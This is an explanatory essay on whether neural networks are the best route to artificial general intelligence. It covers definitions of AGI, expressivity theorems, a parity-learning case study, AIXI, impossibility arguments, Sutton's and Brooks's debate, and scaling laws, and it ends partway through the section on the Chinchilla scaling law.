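# Are neural networks the best route to artificial general intelligence, and how should one choose between approaches?

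## What is meant by AGI and by a route to it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to learn and act well across many domains, including on problems its designers did not foresee. Researchers have tried very different routes to it. Some train neural networks, which is the leading approach today, some write systems that reason with explicit statements and rules, some copy the organisation of the human mind, and many mix these.

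A route to AGI, as used here, is a research approach with a core technique and a plan for building a whole system around it. A technique's ability to do the job is a weak reason to pick it, because another may do the same job with far less work. For example, a reader can find a word in a dictionary of 100,000 entries by checking each entry from the first page, or by opening the book in the middle, discarding the half that cannot contain the word, and repeating. Both methods always work, but the first may take 100,000 looks and the second never takes more than 17. Routes to AGI also differ in how much data, computing time and human labour they need, and in how often they fail. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, argued in 2006 that the choice between routes depends on such differences.

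### Definitions of AGI

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to Mark Gubrud, who used it in 1997 for systems that rival or surpass the human brain and can work wherever human intelligence would otherwise be needed. Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. That book put more weight on an AGI's ability to learn to solve problems it wasn't told about when it was made.

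Later definitions differ mostly in what one would have to measure. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. As 吴 (2026) points out in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, this definition doesn't require human-like thinking. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead compares AI with a well-educated adult. It splits cognition into ten abilities, each weighted 10%, and adapts tests that psychologists use on people. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025), both now old, scored 27% and 57%. Both got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. Under this definition, such a gap limits a model's score to 90%, even though an employer may be able to work around it.

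Burnell and colleagues also list ten faculties, but they propose a profile of separate scores instead of a single total. Each score would be the share of a representative sample of adults that the system outperforms on that faculty. They assess only what a system accomplishes, not how, so a logic-based system and a neural network would take the same tests.

Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, distinguishes how general a system is from how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models were barely articulate but could attempt almost anything in words, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google considers that breadth enough to call them AGI. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who took up the term early, disagrees because he thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole Internet first. The two could accept all the same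 test results and still disagree about whether a system is AGI, because Bach includes efficient learning in the definition.

This is why announcements of AGI settle little. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both said that AGI had arrived or was arriving with the model GPT-6 Astra. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither gave a definition, test or threshold, and no generally accepted empirical test exists. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the stronger claim that more evidence about capability will not end the dispute, because the same system can pass under one definition and fail under another.

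The word "general" causes trouble of its own. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction with a latest update in February 2026, separates four readings:

- The system can solve all problems. Critics attack this version, and no AGI project has adopted it.
- It can solve every problem that humans can solve. People who see large language models as the right path usually have this in mind.
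- It can solve every computable problem. This is the ambition behind AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent, which is exact but which no computer can run.
- It can *try* to solve any problem it can represent. Wang's own logic-based system, NARS, belongs here.

Under the fourth reading, a system can fail and still be general. Wang sees support for this reading in cognitive science, and reports that critics find it vague and unintuitive. The second reading is the popular one, and anyone who ranks routes by scores on human tests has adopted it, knowingly or not. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects it, arguing that a definition with humanity as its only goal cannot be called general.

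### Five aims, and why a good route to one may be a bad route to another

The definitions rest on different ideas of what a machine should have in common with a person. Pei Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) sorts these ideas by describing any agent as three sequences: its percepts P (what comes in), its internal states S, and its actions A (what goes out). The ideas differ in how a computer C has to resemble a human H. The table gives the five answers, with example projects from Wang's online introduction.

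| Aim | What must be similar | Example project | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Inputs, internal states and outputs: P, S and A | Hierarchical Temporal Memory, a model of the neocortex | Some biological detail may be impossible or pointless to copy |
| Behaviour | Inputs and outputs only: P and A | ChatGPT | Human behaviour also depends on psychology and society |
| Capability | The solution to a given problem: one action for one percept | AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program | No particular problem defines intelligence |
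| Function | The mapping from problem to solution, for functions such as learning or planning | Soar, a cognitive architecture | Separately developed functions fit together badly |
| Principle | The mapping from a whole life's experience to a whole life's behaviour | NARS | One theory may not cover everything |

Artificial neural networks do not belong under structure, despite their name, because their designers take inspiration from the brain but do not try to match it. Wang puts ChatGPT under behaviour, which fits a model that learns by imitating human text. It fits less well once developers also reward the model for correct answers, because that is training for capability.

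Wang illustrates the conflict between aims with flight. "To fly" and "to fly as a bird" are both sensible engineering goals, but an engineer who confuses them will reject good designs because they do not flap. The same conflict arises in arithmetic. A machine that has to pass for human in conversation should hesitate over the product of two eight-digit numbers, and sometimes get it wrong. If the aim is capability, the best design uses a calculator. A brain model that used one would fail as a model, even if it gave the right answer. Trying every possibility can be a good route to a capability, but most people would not call it intelligent, and someone looking for principles of rationality under limited resources would learn little from it.

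Wang doubts that achieving the deepest aim would automatically achieve the others. An accurate brain simulation might not behave like a person, in his view, because behaviour also depends on a body and on experience. He regards the five aims as in effect different research fields that share a name for historical reasons.

That seems too strong today. Leading systems hold human-like conversations and solve hard technical problems with largely the same machinery, so progress on behaviour has carried over considerably to capability. Wang allows that the aims "often (though not always)" call for different designs. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a published reply, argues that success at tasks should play a somewhat larger role in his preferred definition of intelligence, "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". But his practical advice holds up. A project can serve several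 aims, but its developers need to know which takes priority when they conflict.

### The main techniques

A **neural network** consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds the results and passes on the sum, usually after applying a simple non-linear function. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are correct. For example, the smallest possible network, with one weight w, could learn the price of apples from one receipt showing that three apples cost 6 euros.

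The network computes 3w. With w = 1 it outputs 3, which is 3 below the target of 6, so the squared error is 9. The slope of that error with respect to w is 2 × (3w − 6) × 3, or −18 when w = 1, so raising w will lower the error. Gradient descent takes a small step against the slope. With a step size of 0.05, w becomes 1 + 0.05 × 18 = 1.9. The next two steps bring it to 1.99 and then 1.999, approaching the true price of 2. Training a large network adjusts billions of weights at once in this way, using an algorithm called backpropagation to compute all the slopes in one backward pass.

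A **large language model** (LLM) is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. After "The capital of France is", a half-trained model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.2. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, here 1.61. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to raise the probability, and at 0.9 the error falls to 0.11. Musser notes that predicting the next word well requires a good deal of knowledge about the world as well as grammar. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions.

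A **reasoning model** is an LLM that developers have further trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. They often do this by rewarding attempts whose final answer a program can check. Asked for 17 × 24, such a model may write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68 before answering 408. Each line it writes becomes input for the next, but writing these steps takes more computation per question.

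**Logic-based systems** store beliefs as statements and derive new ones by rules of inference. Suppose a system has two beliefs: every invoice above 1,000 euros needs a signature, and invoice 52 is for 1,400 euros. A standard rule lets it conclude "x has property B" from "everything of kind A has property B" and "x is of kind A". The system can therefore add a third belief, that invoice 52 needs a signature, without changing any weights or needing any examples. But somebody had to supply the first statement, or the system had to acquire it another way.

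**Search** means generating possible steps and testing where they lead. A walker who has three choices at each of ten junctions faces 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible routes. A program can try them all, or it can try the promising ones first by using a heuristic, a rule of thumb such as "prefer streets that head towards the station".

**Program synthesis** searches through possible programs for one that fits the given examples. Suppose the program must turn 2 into 5 and 5 into 11. "Add 3" fits only the first example, but "double it and add 1" fits both and works equally well on numbers in the millions. The search is difficult because the number of possible programs grows so quickly with their length. With 20 possible instructions, there are 3.2 million programs of five instructions and about ten trillion of ten.

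Logic, search and program synthesis are all symbolic methods, which manipulate explicit symbols by stated rules. A builder can combine them with neural networks. AlphaGo, for example, used neural networks to judge positions and search to look ahead.

### Three ways to build a whole system

A route to AGI needs both a technique and a strategy for developing it into a complete system. Wang's online introduction distinguishes three such strategies.

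In the *hybrid* strategy, researchers first develop separate abilities, each with whatever theory suits it, and then combine them. For example, different teams would build a vision program, a planner and a language program. The parts may rest on incompatible assumptions. In an interview for Emerj's *Putting the Horse Before the Cart May Lead the Way*, Wang expected such parts to fail to work together 9.99 times out of 10, though he did not call the strategy impossible.

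The *integrated* strategy starts from the overall design, or architecture, and then fills in the modules, possibly using several techniques. *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (de los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib, 2026) uses a car assembly line to explain the difference between architecture and implementation. The line fixes the order of work, such as mounting the axle before the wheel, but not whether a worker or a robot tightens the bolts. Likewise, two AI systems can share a cycle of perceiving, inferring, acting and updating, even if one uses a neural network for inference and the other uses a logic. Most cognitive architectures, including Soar, follow this strategy, and their builders struggle with how to divide the system into modules and coordinate them.

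Under the *unified* strategy, builders extend a single core technique step by step. Wang puts his own attempt, NARS, in this class, along with AIXI and ChatGPT. The worry is that one technique may not extend far enough.

Researchers classify the same system differently. *Evolving Cognitive Architectures* (Serov, 2026) calls Soar "hybrid" because it combines symbolic processing with processing of raw signals, but in Wang's terms it is integrated, because the design came first. Current LLM products are also hard to place in Wang's categories, because the core is one trained network but it now calls calculators, search engines and other programs to cover its weak spots. Burnell and colleagues think it will become increasingly impractical to isolate the core model, and they recommend testing the whole system, tools included. They admit that a model will then look more intelligent when somebody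 builds better software around it. This matters when comparing routes, because a high score for a system with a neural network at its centre may be partly due to the symbolic tools around it.

As of December 2026, systems built on LLMs dominate the field in both investment and results. Work continues on other routes, including logic-based systems, cognitive architectures, and world models, which predict how a physical situation will change. *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (O'Brien, 2026) describes a growing number of entrepreneurs working on world models.

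## Why being able to do something in principle does not settle the choice

People arguing over routes to AGI often claim that one approach lacks some ability, such as that neural networks cannot reason or that logic cannot learn to see. Pei Wang's *Artificial General Intelligence and Classical Neural Network* (2006) contains a reply to most claims of this kind. In *Selected Papers of Pei Wang*, Wang describes the paper as being about the strength and weakness of neural networks as general-purpose systems, but the reply applies equally to rival approaches.

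Wang distinguishes three frameworks for describing an intelligent system. In a dynamical framework, the system is a set of numbers that change according to equations, as in a neural network. In an inferential framework, it is a set of beliefs with rules for deriving new ones. In a computational framework, it is a set of data structures with algorithms that work on them.

Each framework can implement the others. A neural unit that adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 only if the sum exceeds 1.5 computes the logical "and". A threshold of 0.5 turns it into "or", and a negative weight gives "not". Digital circuits consist of such operations, so a large enough network can do the work of any circuit. Conversely, ordinary computers train and run neural networks, and a logic-based system could do the same arithmetic as a very long series of inferences. If we ignore the resources required,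 the three frameworks differ little in what they can do. The choice therefore depends on which is preferable for a given problem, and Wang's own objections to the neural networks of the time were of that sort.

The word "can" is also ambiguous in practice. Wang points out that people who say a system can do something have often seen it do so once, which is much less than succeeding in most cases.

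### What the equivalence results guarantee

The best-known result about what neural networks can represent is the universal approximation theorem. George Cybenko proved a version in 1989 for networks with one hidden layer, meaning one layer of units between the inputs and the output. Such a network computes

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_N σ(w_N·x + b_N),

where x is the list of inputs, N is the number of hidden units and σ is the function that each unit applies to its weighted sum. Cybenko assumed that σ is continuous and S-shaped, approaching 0 on one side and 1 on the other, and that every input lies between 0 and 1. Then for any continuous target function and any tolerance, some choice of N and the weights keeps the network within that tolerance everywhere. Kurt Hornik showed in 1991 that the S shape is unnecessary. Any continuous, bounded, non-constant σ will do, on any closed and bounded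 region.

With one input, subtracting a steep S-curve from a copy shifted slightly to the left leaves a narrow bump. Bumps of different heights, placed side by side, can approximate any continuous curve, much as a bar chart does. A hundred bumps give a resolution of one hundredth, but with ten inputs, a grid of the same resolution has 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, cells. Real networks often need far fewer units than this crude construction, but the theorem doesn't set an upper limit on N or show how to find the weights. It also covers only the chosen region, so a network that follows x² closely between 0 and 1 may output anything at x = 10.

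Other results concern whole computations. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite table of instructions and an unlimited tape to write on, and it can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. A system is Turing complete if it can imitate every Turing machine. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in the 1990s that recurrent networks, whose outputs feed back in as inputs, are Turing complete even with a fixed number of units and weights that are simple fractions. Their proof requires that a unit's value can have any number of digits, because the network stores the whole tape in those digits. If the number of digits is fixed, the network has only finitely many states and is not Turing complete.

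Rule systems with unlimited working memory are Turing complete as well, because they can directly apply a Turing machine's instructions. Those instructions are themselves rules, such as "if in state 3 and reading a 1, write a 0, move right and go to state 5".

The transformer, the kind of network behind almost all LLMs, passes its input through a fixed number of layers. If it has to answer at once, it gets the same number of consecutive stages for ten words as for ten thousand. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what it gains by writing intermediate steps first. For example, suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and then swaps the cups many times. A transformer that writes down the ball's position after each swap only has to do one easy step at a time, but one that answers at once has to combine all the swaps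 in a fixed number of stages.

| Written steps for an input of length n | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, the class that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve |
| About log n | Only problems that need very little memory (about log n) |
| About n | Every task for a finite-state machine, including the cup game |
| A fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows as a fixed power of n |
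| No limit | Everything that a Turing machine can compute |

The last row comes from *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), which also explains how the imitation works. The transformer writes down each step the machine takes. To find the symbol now under the machine's reading head, it adds up all earlier movements to get the head's position, finds the last step at which the head was there, and reads what the machine wrote at that step.

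These results have conditions too. The numbers inside the transformer may need more digits as the text gets longer, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its length. For their positive results, Merrill and Sabharwal assume an idealised form of attention, the mechanism by which each position draws on earlier ones, and a slightly generalised normalisation step. The negative result on the cup game depends on the unproved belief that a certain class of problems is larger than TC⁰. As of August 2026, according to Kolaitis and Sengupta, nobody had even ruled out that TC⁰ contains every problem solvable in polynomial time.

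*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) tested transformers on four arithmetic problems. On the three that are inherently serial, they succeeded only when they wrote out intermediate steps. But a system that can solve a problem in principle may still take too long to do it. Merrill and Sabharwal consider a polynomial number of steps with a large transformer "likely intractable in practice".

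### Learning which of 50 switches control a lamp

Expressive power leaves out four things: running time, the size of the representation, whether a training method will find it (learnability), and how much data that takes. A technique can do well on one of these and be hopeless on another.

Suppose a panel has 50 switches and one lamp. Some of the switches control the lamp, and flipping any one of them changes it, as with two staircase switches that control the same light. The lamp is on when an odd number of these switches are up, a rule mathematicians call a parity function. Each example shows a random setting of all 50 switches and whether the lamp is on, and the learner has to work out which switches matter.

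A lookup table for this puzzle has one row for each of the 2⁵⁰ (about 1.1 × 10¹⁵) settings. At one bit per row, it would take up about 140 terabytes, which is possible to store. Filling it is harder, because a row stays blank until the learner has seen that exact setting. Even at a million different settings a second, seeing them all would take about 36 years.

A neural network solves the problem of size. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) proved that one hidden layer with slightly more than 1.5 units per switch can represent any parity. For 50 switches, that means 76 units and fewer than 4,000 weights. In this construction, each hidden unit receives the number of controlling switches that are up. The hidden units work in groups of three, and each group produces a signal for exactly one value of that number. The output unit adds up the signals.

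Someone who builds this network by hand must already know which switches matter, while gradient descent has to learn this during training. Gradient descent could learn the price of apples because estimates closer to the true price had smaller errors. Here, a closer guess doesn't have a smaller error, because a guess about which switches matter predicts the lamp correctly half the time whether it is wrong about one switch or all 50.

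Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculated how little the gradient depends on which switches control the output. They compared the gradient for one set of switches with the average over all possible sets. The expected squared difference is at most G²/2ᵈ, where d is the number of switches and G measures how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. For 50 switches, the typical difference is at most G/2²⁵, or about one part in 34 million of G. A gradient estimated from m examples has a random error of roughly G/√m, so by a rough calculation, detecting the difference takes about 2⁵⁰ examples, as many as the table has rows. The bound holds for every architecture, so making the network deeper or wider does not solve the problem. Their experiment used ten hidden units per switch, far more than the solution requires. Accuracy fell as they added switches, and at around 30 it was no better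 than chance after a reasonable training time.

Elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, does far better. Let v₁ be 1 if switch 1 matters and 0 if it does not, and likewise for the others. Suppose there are only three switches. The lamp is on when switches 1 and 2 are up, off when 2 and 3 are up, and off when all three are up. If 1 stands for odd and 0 for even, this gives

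v₁ + v₂ = 1, v₂ + v₃ = 0, v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = 0.

Adding the first equation to the third cancels v₁ and v₂, because any whole number added to itself is even, and leaves v₃ = 1. The second equation then gives v₂ = 1 and the first gives v₁ = 0, so switches 2 and 3 control the lamp.

With 50 switches, no method can guarantee the right answer from fewer than 50 examples, because there are 2⁵⁰ possibilities and each example gives only one yes-or-no answer. Sixty random examples are enough about 99.9% of the time. Solving the equations takes at most about 150,000 single-bit operations, which a computer does in a fraction of a second.

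The comparison is not quite fair, because someone had to build into elimination the knowledge that the lamp follows a parity. If the lamp followed some other rule, the same program would find nothing or give a wrong answer. More generally, no learner beats the rest when averaged over all possible problems (the no-free-lunch theorem). Still, a designer who has such knowledge would be foolish not to use it, and elimination uses it with almost no computation.

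Nor does the result mean that neural networks cannot learn parities. Much depends on the set-up:

- Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, strengthened the negative side. The older bounds only imply that some parity will be hard for any given training method. They proved that for networks with one hidden layer, a common kind of gradient descent fails on every single parity above a minimal size.
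- If all the switches matter and the designer knows it, a suitable recurrent network can learn the task, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note.
- *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves that gradient descent with small batches of examples can learn any parity in polynomial time, provided that someone prepares the starting weights with great care. The preparation requires no knowledge of which switches matter. In effect, the prepared network carries out a different learning algorithm, so this is Wang's equivalence at work, with one framework implementing another at extra cost.

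A current LLM has a simpler way out, which is to write an elimination program and run it.

Elimination is also unreliable when the data contain errors. Suppose that one lamp reading in ten is wrong. Elimination adds equations together, so the errors accumulate, and the sum of 25 such readings is right only 50.2% of the time. For 50 switches, a program could instead solve batches of 50 examples, testing each answer on fresh examples, until one batch has no errors. This is practical because about one batch in 194 has none. For 500 switches, each batch needs 500 examples and only about one in 8 × 10²² has no errors, so the method is no longer practical.

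Nobody knows a good method for large noisy cases. According to *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy $k$-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026), researchers widely conjecture that the problem is hard even when only about one in √n readings is wrong, where n is the number of switches, and the best known algorithms are far from polynomial time. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) assumes that no polynomial-time algorithm, even a randomized one, reliably finds the secret set once the problem is large enough. Yet a noisy parity is easy to express. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) expresses one with a simple rule that generates a bit at a time, using weights of moderate size, and shows that learning the rule is hard under a similar assumption. Noise therefore removes elimination's advantage without giving neural networks one. The noisy problem is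 easier if only a few switches matter, so here too the right method depends on what the designer knows beforehand.

### Image recognition, where the advantage is reversed

Hand-written rules for recognising a cat in a photograph exist in principle, because anyone with a trained network could copy out its weights and arithmetic as an enormous list of rules. But nobody has managed to write a good list without training. A rule might begin with two pointed ears, but someone would then have to define a pointed ear in terms of pixel brightness, from every angle and in every light, and allow for cats with one ear hidden. Listing the answer for every possible image is also impractical, since there are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible black-and-white images of just 28 × 28 pixels.

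Gradient descent suits this problem because being close does help. A network that responds to roughly the right shapes makes slightly fewer mistakes than one that does not, and training can build on the improvement. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, the neural network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton left the right label out of its five best guesses for 15.3% of photographs. The runner-up, which used hand-designed features, did so for 26.2%.

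Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also built a problem that contains both difficulties. The input is a series of small images, each showing a sloping line, and the task is to tell whether the number of lines that slope one way is odd or even. A network given only the final answer during training did worse as the series got longer, until it made no progress even after 20,000 training steps. When they also gave the network the slope of each line, it did much better after only 2,500 steps. This required a label for every image and a designer who saw how to divide the problem.

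### AIXI, an optimal agent that no computer can run

Marcus Hutter designed AIXI without regard to how much computation it would need. AIXI considers every program that could be producing what the agent observes and discards those that contradict the observations so far. Each remaining program gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length in bits, so a 10-bit program counts about a thousand times as much as a 20-bit one. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected total reward under this weighted mixture. It would need few examples to solve the lamp puzzle, even without being told that the lamp follows a parity. Wang quotes the project's claim that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible".

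AIXI is uncomputable because finding which programs fit the observations requires determining whether a program that has printed nothing so far ever will, and no algorithm can decide that in general. Hutter therefore devised AIXItl, a variant that considers only programs of up to l bits that answer within time t. He describes it as effectively more intelligent than any other algorithm with the same limits. But choosing each action takes computing time of the order of t × 2ˡ. If l is 1,000 bits, about the length of one sentence of text, 2ˡ is roughly 10³⁰¹.

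Even AIXI's optimality depends on the choice of programming language, because the length of a program varies with the language. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a bad choice can make AIXI behave very badly. Theorists can still use AIXI as an exact statement of what an agent should aim for, but an engineer comparing routes learns almost nothing from its optimality.

### Claims that a route cannot work

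Proofs that a network cannot do something need the same care as proofs that it can. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied networks with a single layer of trainable weights, which add up their weighted inputs and output 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold T. Such a network cannot compute even whether a lamp controlled by two switches is on. Suppose each input is 1 when its switch is up and 0 when it is down. The lamp is off with both switches down, so T must be at least 0. It is on with either switch up alone, so the weights w₁ and w₂ must each exceed T. But then w₁ + w₂ exceeds 2T, and therefore T, so the network would output 1 with both switches up, when the lamp should be off.

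Minsky and Papert also allowed fixed feature detectors between the inputs and the trainable layer. They proved that at least one detector must take all n bits as input to compute their parity. These theorems still hold for that design, but they don't apply to networks with another trainable layer, as the 76-unit network for 50 switches shows. Minsky and Papert knew that more layers could represent more functions, but they suspected that research on such networks would be sterile. That was an opinion about what the networks could learn, and the success of backpropagation from 1986 onwards refuted it for most problems people care about. They were partly right about parities, because the extra layer lets the network represent the function but doesn't make it easy to learn.

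Another argument starts from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Any consistent system with fixed axioms, truth-preserving rules, and enough arithmetic cannot prove some true statement. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that people can see that this statement is true, so minds must differ from machines. The physicist Roger Penrose later argued along similar lines. Wang replies in *Three Fundamental Misconceptions of Artificial Intelligence* that many AI systems do not meet the theorem's conditions, because they keep acquiring knowledge, draw plausible conclusions that later evidence may overturn, and can hold contradictory beliefs. Like people, such systems still leave many questions undecided.

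Lucas's answer is that a computer is deterministic at the hardware level, so it must correspond to some formal system. Wang objects that a description of the machine's initial state is not a set of axioms, because parts of it become false as the machine runs. He adds that a fact about one level need not hold at another. For example, computers can process decimal numbers even though their circuits work with bits.

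Even if the argument succeeded, it would not help us choose between routes, because it would rule out every program, whether logical or neural. The same problem weakens some recent claims, such as Bui's (2025) claim in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* that AGI cannot emerge from current neural network paradigms "regardless of scale". Bui's grounds include a Gödelian argument and the Chinese Room, John Searle's thought experiment about someone who answers questions in Chinese by following rules without understanding a word. Both apply to programs in general. Bui also appeals to neuroscience and learning theory, which could count against neural networks in particular. But a claim about current paradigms at any size would leave open what a different training method or an added memory could do.

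### When a proof of impossibility does settle the choice

A proof of impossibility settles a choice if its conditions hold for the intended system and would be impractical to change. If a chip has room for only one layer of weights, its designer can stop trying to make it compute the two-switch parity. If a widely held belief in complexity theory is correct, a transformer cannot find the answer to a long cup game in one pass, so developers who need that answer should let the transformer write out steps or use another program. Some limits apply to every route. No program can decide for all programs whether they will ever stop, so a customer who asks for one has to ask for something else, such as a checker that sometimes answers "don't know".

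Many impossibility results depend on assumptions that may turn out to be false. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, which is about puzzles with n on-off variables and a list of rules. Each rule names settings for three variables and requires at least one of them to hold. There are 2ⁿ combinations to try, and the hypothesis was that every method of solving these puzzles needs time that grows exponentially with n. Voss (2026) reports in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* that models from OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. 许 (2026) reports in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* that OpenAI checked its proof with Lean. Because of the refutation, results of the form "no fast method exists if the hypothesis is true" are no longer evidence that no fast method exists.

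The refutation showed that an algorithm can beat brute force in principle, but it did not change which method is preferable for any real puzzle. By Voss's account, Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only on puzzles with more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Popular AI (2026) also points out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that the refutation does not provide a practical shortcut for every difficult problem.

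Most hardness results are also about the worst case. Computer scientists call a problem NP-complete if its solutions are easy to check and a fast method for it would give fast methods for every other problem whose solutions are easy to check. *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), a Computational Complexity blog post on teaching the subject, treats NP-completeness as a starting point for trying other approaches, whereas textbooks once treated it as a reason to give up. The post's reason is that current tools can solve or approximate many of the cases that come up in practice, such as planning a salesman's round trip.

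A lower bound that depends on no assumption is more final than one that does. In November 2026, OpenAI proved that multiplying two large n × n matrices takes at least about n^2.25 operations, which matches a method it had found in October. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the true exponent was 2. Nobody needs to look for a better exponent now, but anyone multiplying matrices of a particular size must still compare running times, because the exponent leaves out constant factors.

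## The case for neural networks

The case for neural networks is about what it takes to build and improve a system, not what a system can represent. The same learning method works on almost any kind of data, training finds the features that people would otherwise write by hand, and results improve with more computation. According to *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the techniques that seem to give modern AI its separate abilities mostly harness an intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, training a network to predict a very large body of data.

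Predicting text well requires skills as well as the knowledge of the world that Musser mentions. For example, a network predicts the next move in the written record of a chess game better if it keeps track of the pieces. Nobody has to program such skills, because gradient descent favours any weights that lower the prediction error.

The features arise in the same way. The network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition developed detectors for edges and patches of colour in its first layer that its designers had not specified. The same method also applies to data unrelated to language. *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) trained a transformer on measurements of single biological cells. A formula devised for language models fitted the errors of the paper's 22 training runs to within about 2%. The inference rules of a logic-based system are just as general,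 but somebody still has to supply or discover the statements about cells.

### Sutton's argument and Brooks's reply

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known version of the argument about computation in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Researchers tend to plan as if their computation will stay fixed, so they improve their systems by building in what they know about the subject. This helps at first and is satisfying, but computation keeps getting cheaper. If its price halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much after ten years, while a hand-written rule gets no better. Eventually a general method that can use the extra computation overtakes the hand-built one.

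Sutton gives four examples. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. About 20 years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract in a competition in the 1970s, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. In vision, trained networks replaced hand-designed features.

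The chess example is weak evidence for neural networks, though, because Kasparov's opponent, IBM's Deep Blue, had none. It judged positions by thousands of features that its builders had chosen. Sutton recommends search as well as learning, and search is a symbolic method. His argument therefore counts against any approach that depends on experts writing down what they know, but it favours neural networks over symbolic methods that don't, such as search, only if the networks make better use of added computation. Sutton has since also criticised LLMs for relying on human text.

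The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human ingenuity had moved elsewhere rather than become less important. The image networks of the time were convolutional, meaning they applied the same small detectors at every position in a picture. Their designers had built in the knowledge that an object can appear anywhere. Brooks thought that making a network learn this from examples would take several orders of magnitude more computation.

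Brooks also describes a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People know that stop signs are red, but the network could not reliably work out an object's colour from the pixels. Adding millions of labelled pictures might correct this, but people would be putting their knowledge into the labels. Brooks wants researchers to count the total cost of a solution, including the labelling and the electricity.

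Later evidence supports each of them on a different point. In 2020, Google researchers showed that a transformer with very little built-in knowledge of images could beat the best convolutional networks after training on up to 300 million pictures. When trained on only 1.3 million, it did worse than convolutional networks of similar size. The convolutional networks' built-in knowledge substituted for data, and it is still useful when data are scarce.

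In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained networks on combinations of them, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Six years of better data improved results as much as 12 times more computation would, compared with 3.7 times more for better models and training methods. This fits Brooks's account of where the ingenuity went, since much of the gain from data came from people finding better ways to collect and filter text.

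Their largest training runs used 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, though, about one ten-millionth as many as some leading models used. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large networks, and that the main benefit of better models has been to make very large training runs possible. Human work on data is also more general than the kind Sutton warned against. Unlike a better chess rule, which improves only chess, a better filter for web pages can improve a model's answers about both law and cooking.

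### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the errors of smaller training runs and use to predict the error of a larger one. The best-known example comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), a DeepMind paper usually called the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced. The researchers trained more than 400 language models and arrived at

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

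N is the number of parameters (mostly weights) and D is the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the training text. The loss is the average error per token, on the same logarithmic scale as before. Even an ideal predictor would have a loss of 1.69, because text is never completely predictable. The next term is how much the network's limited size adds to the loss, and the last is how much the limited amount of training text adds.

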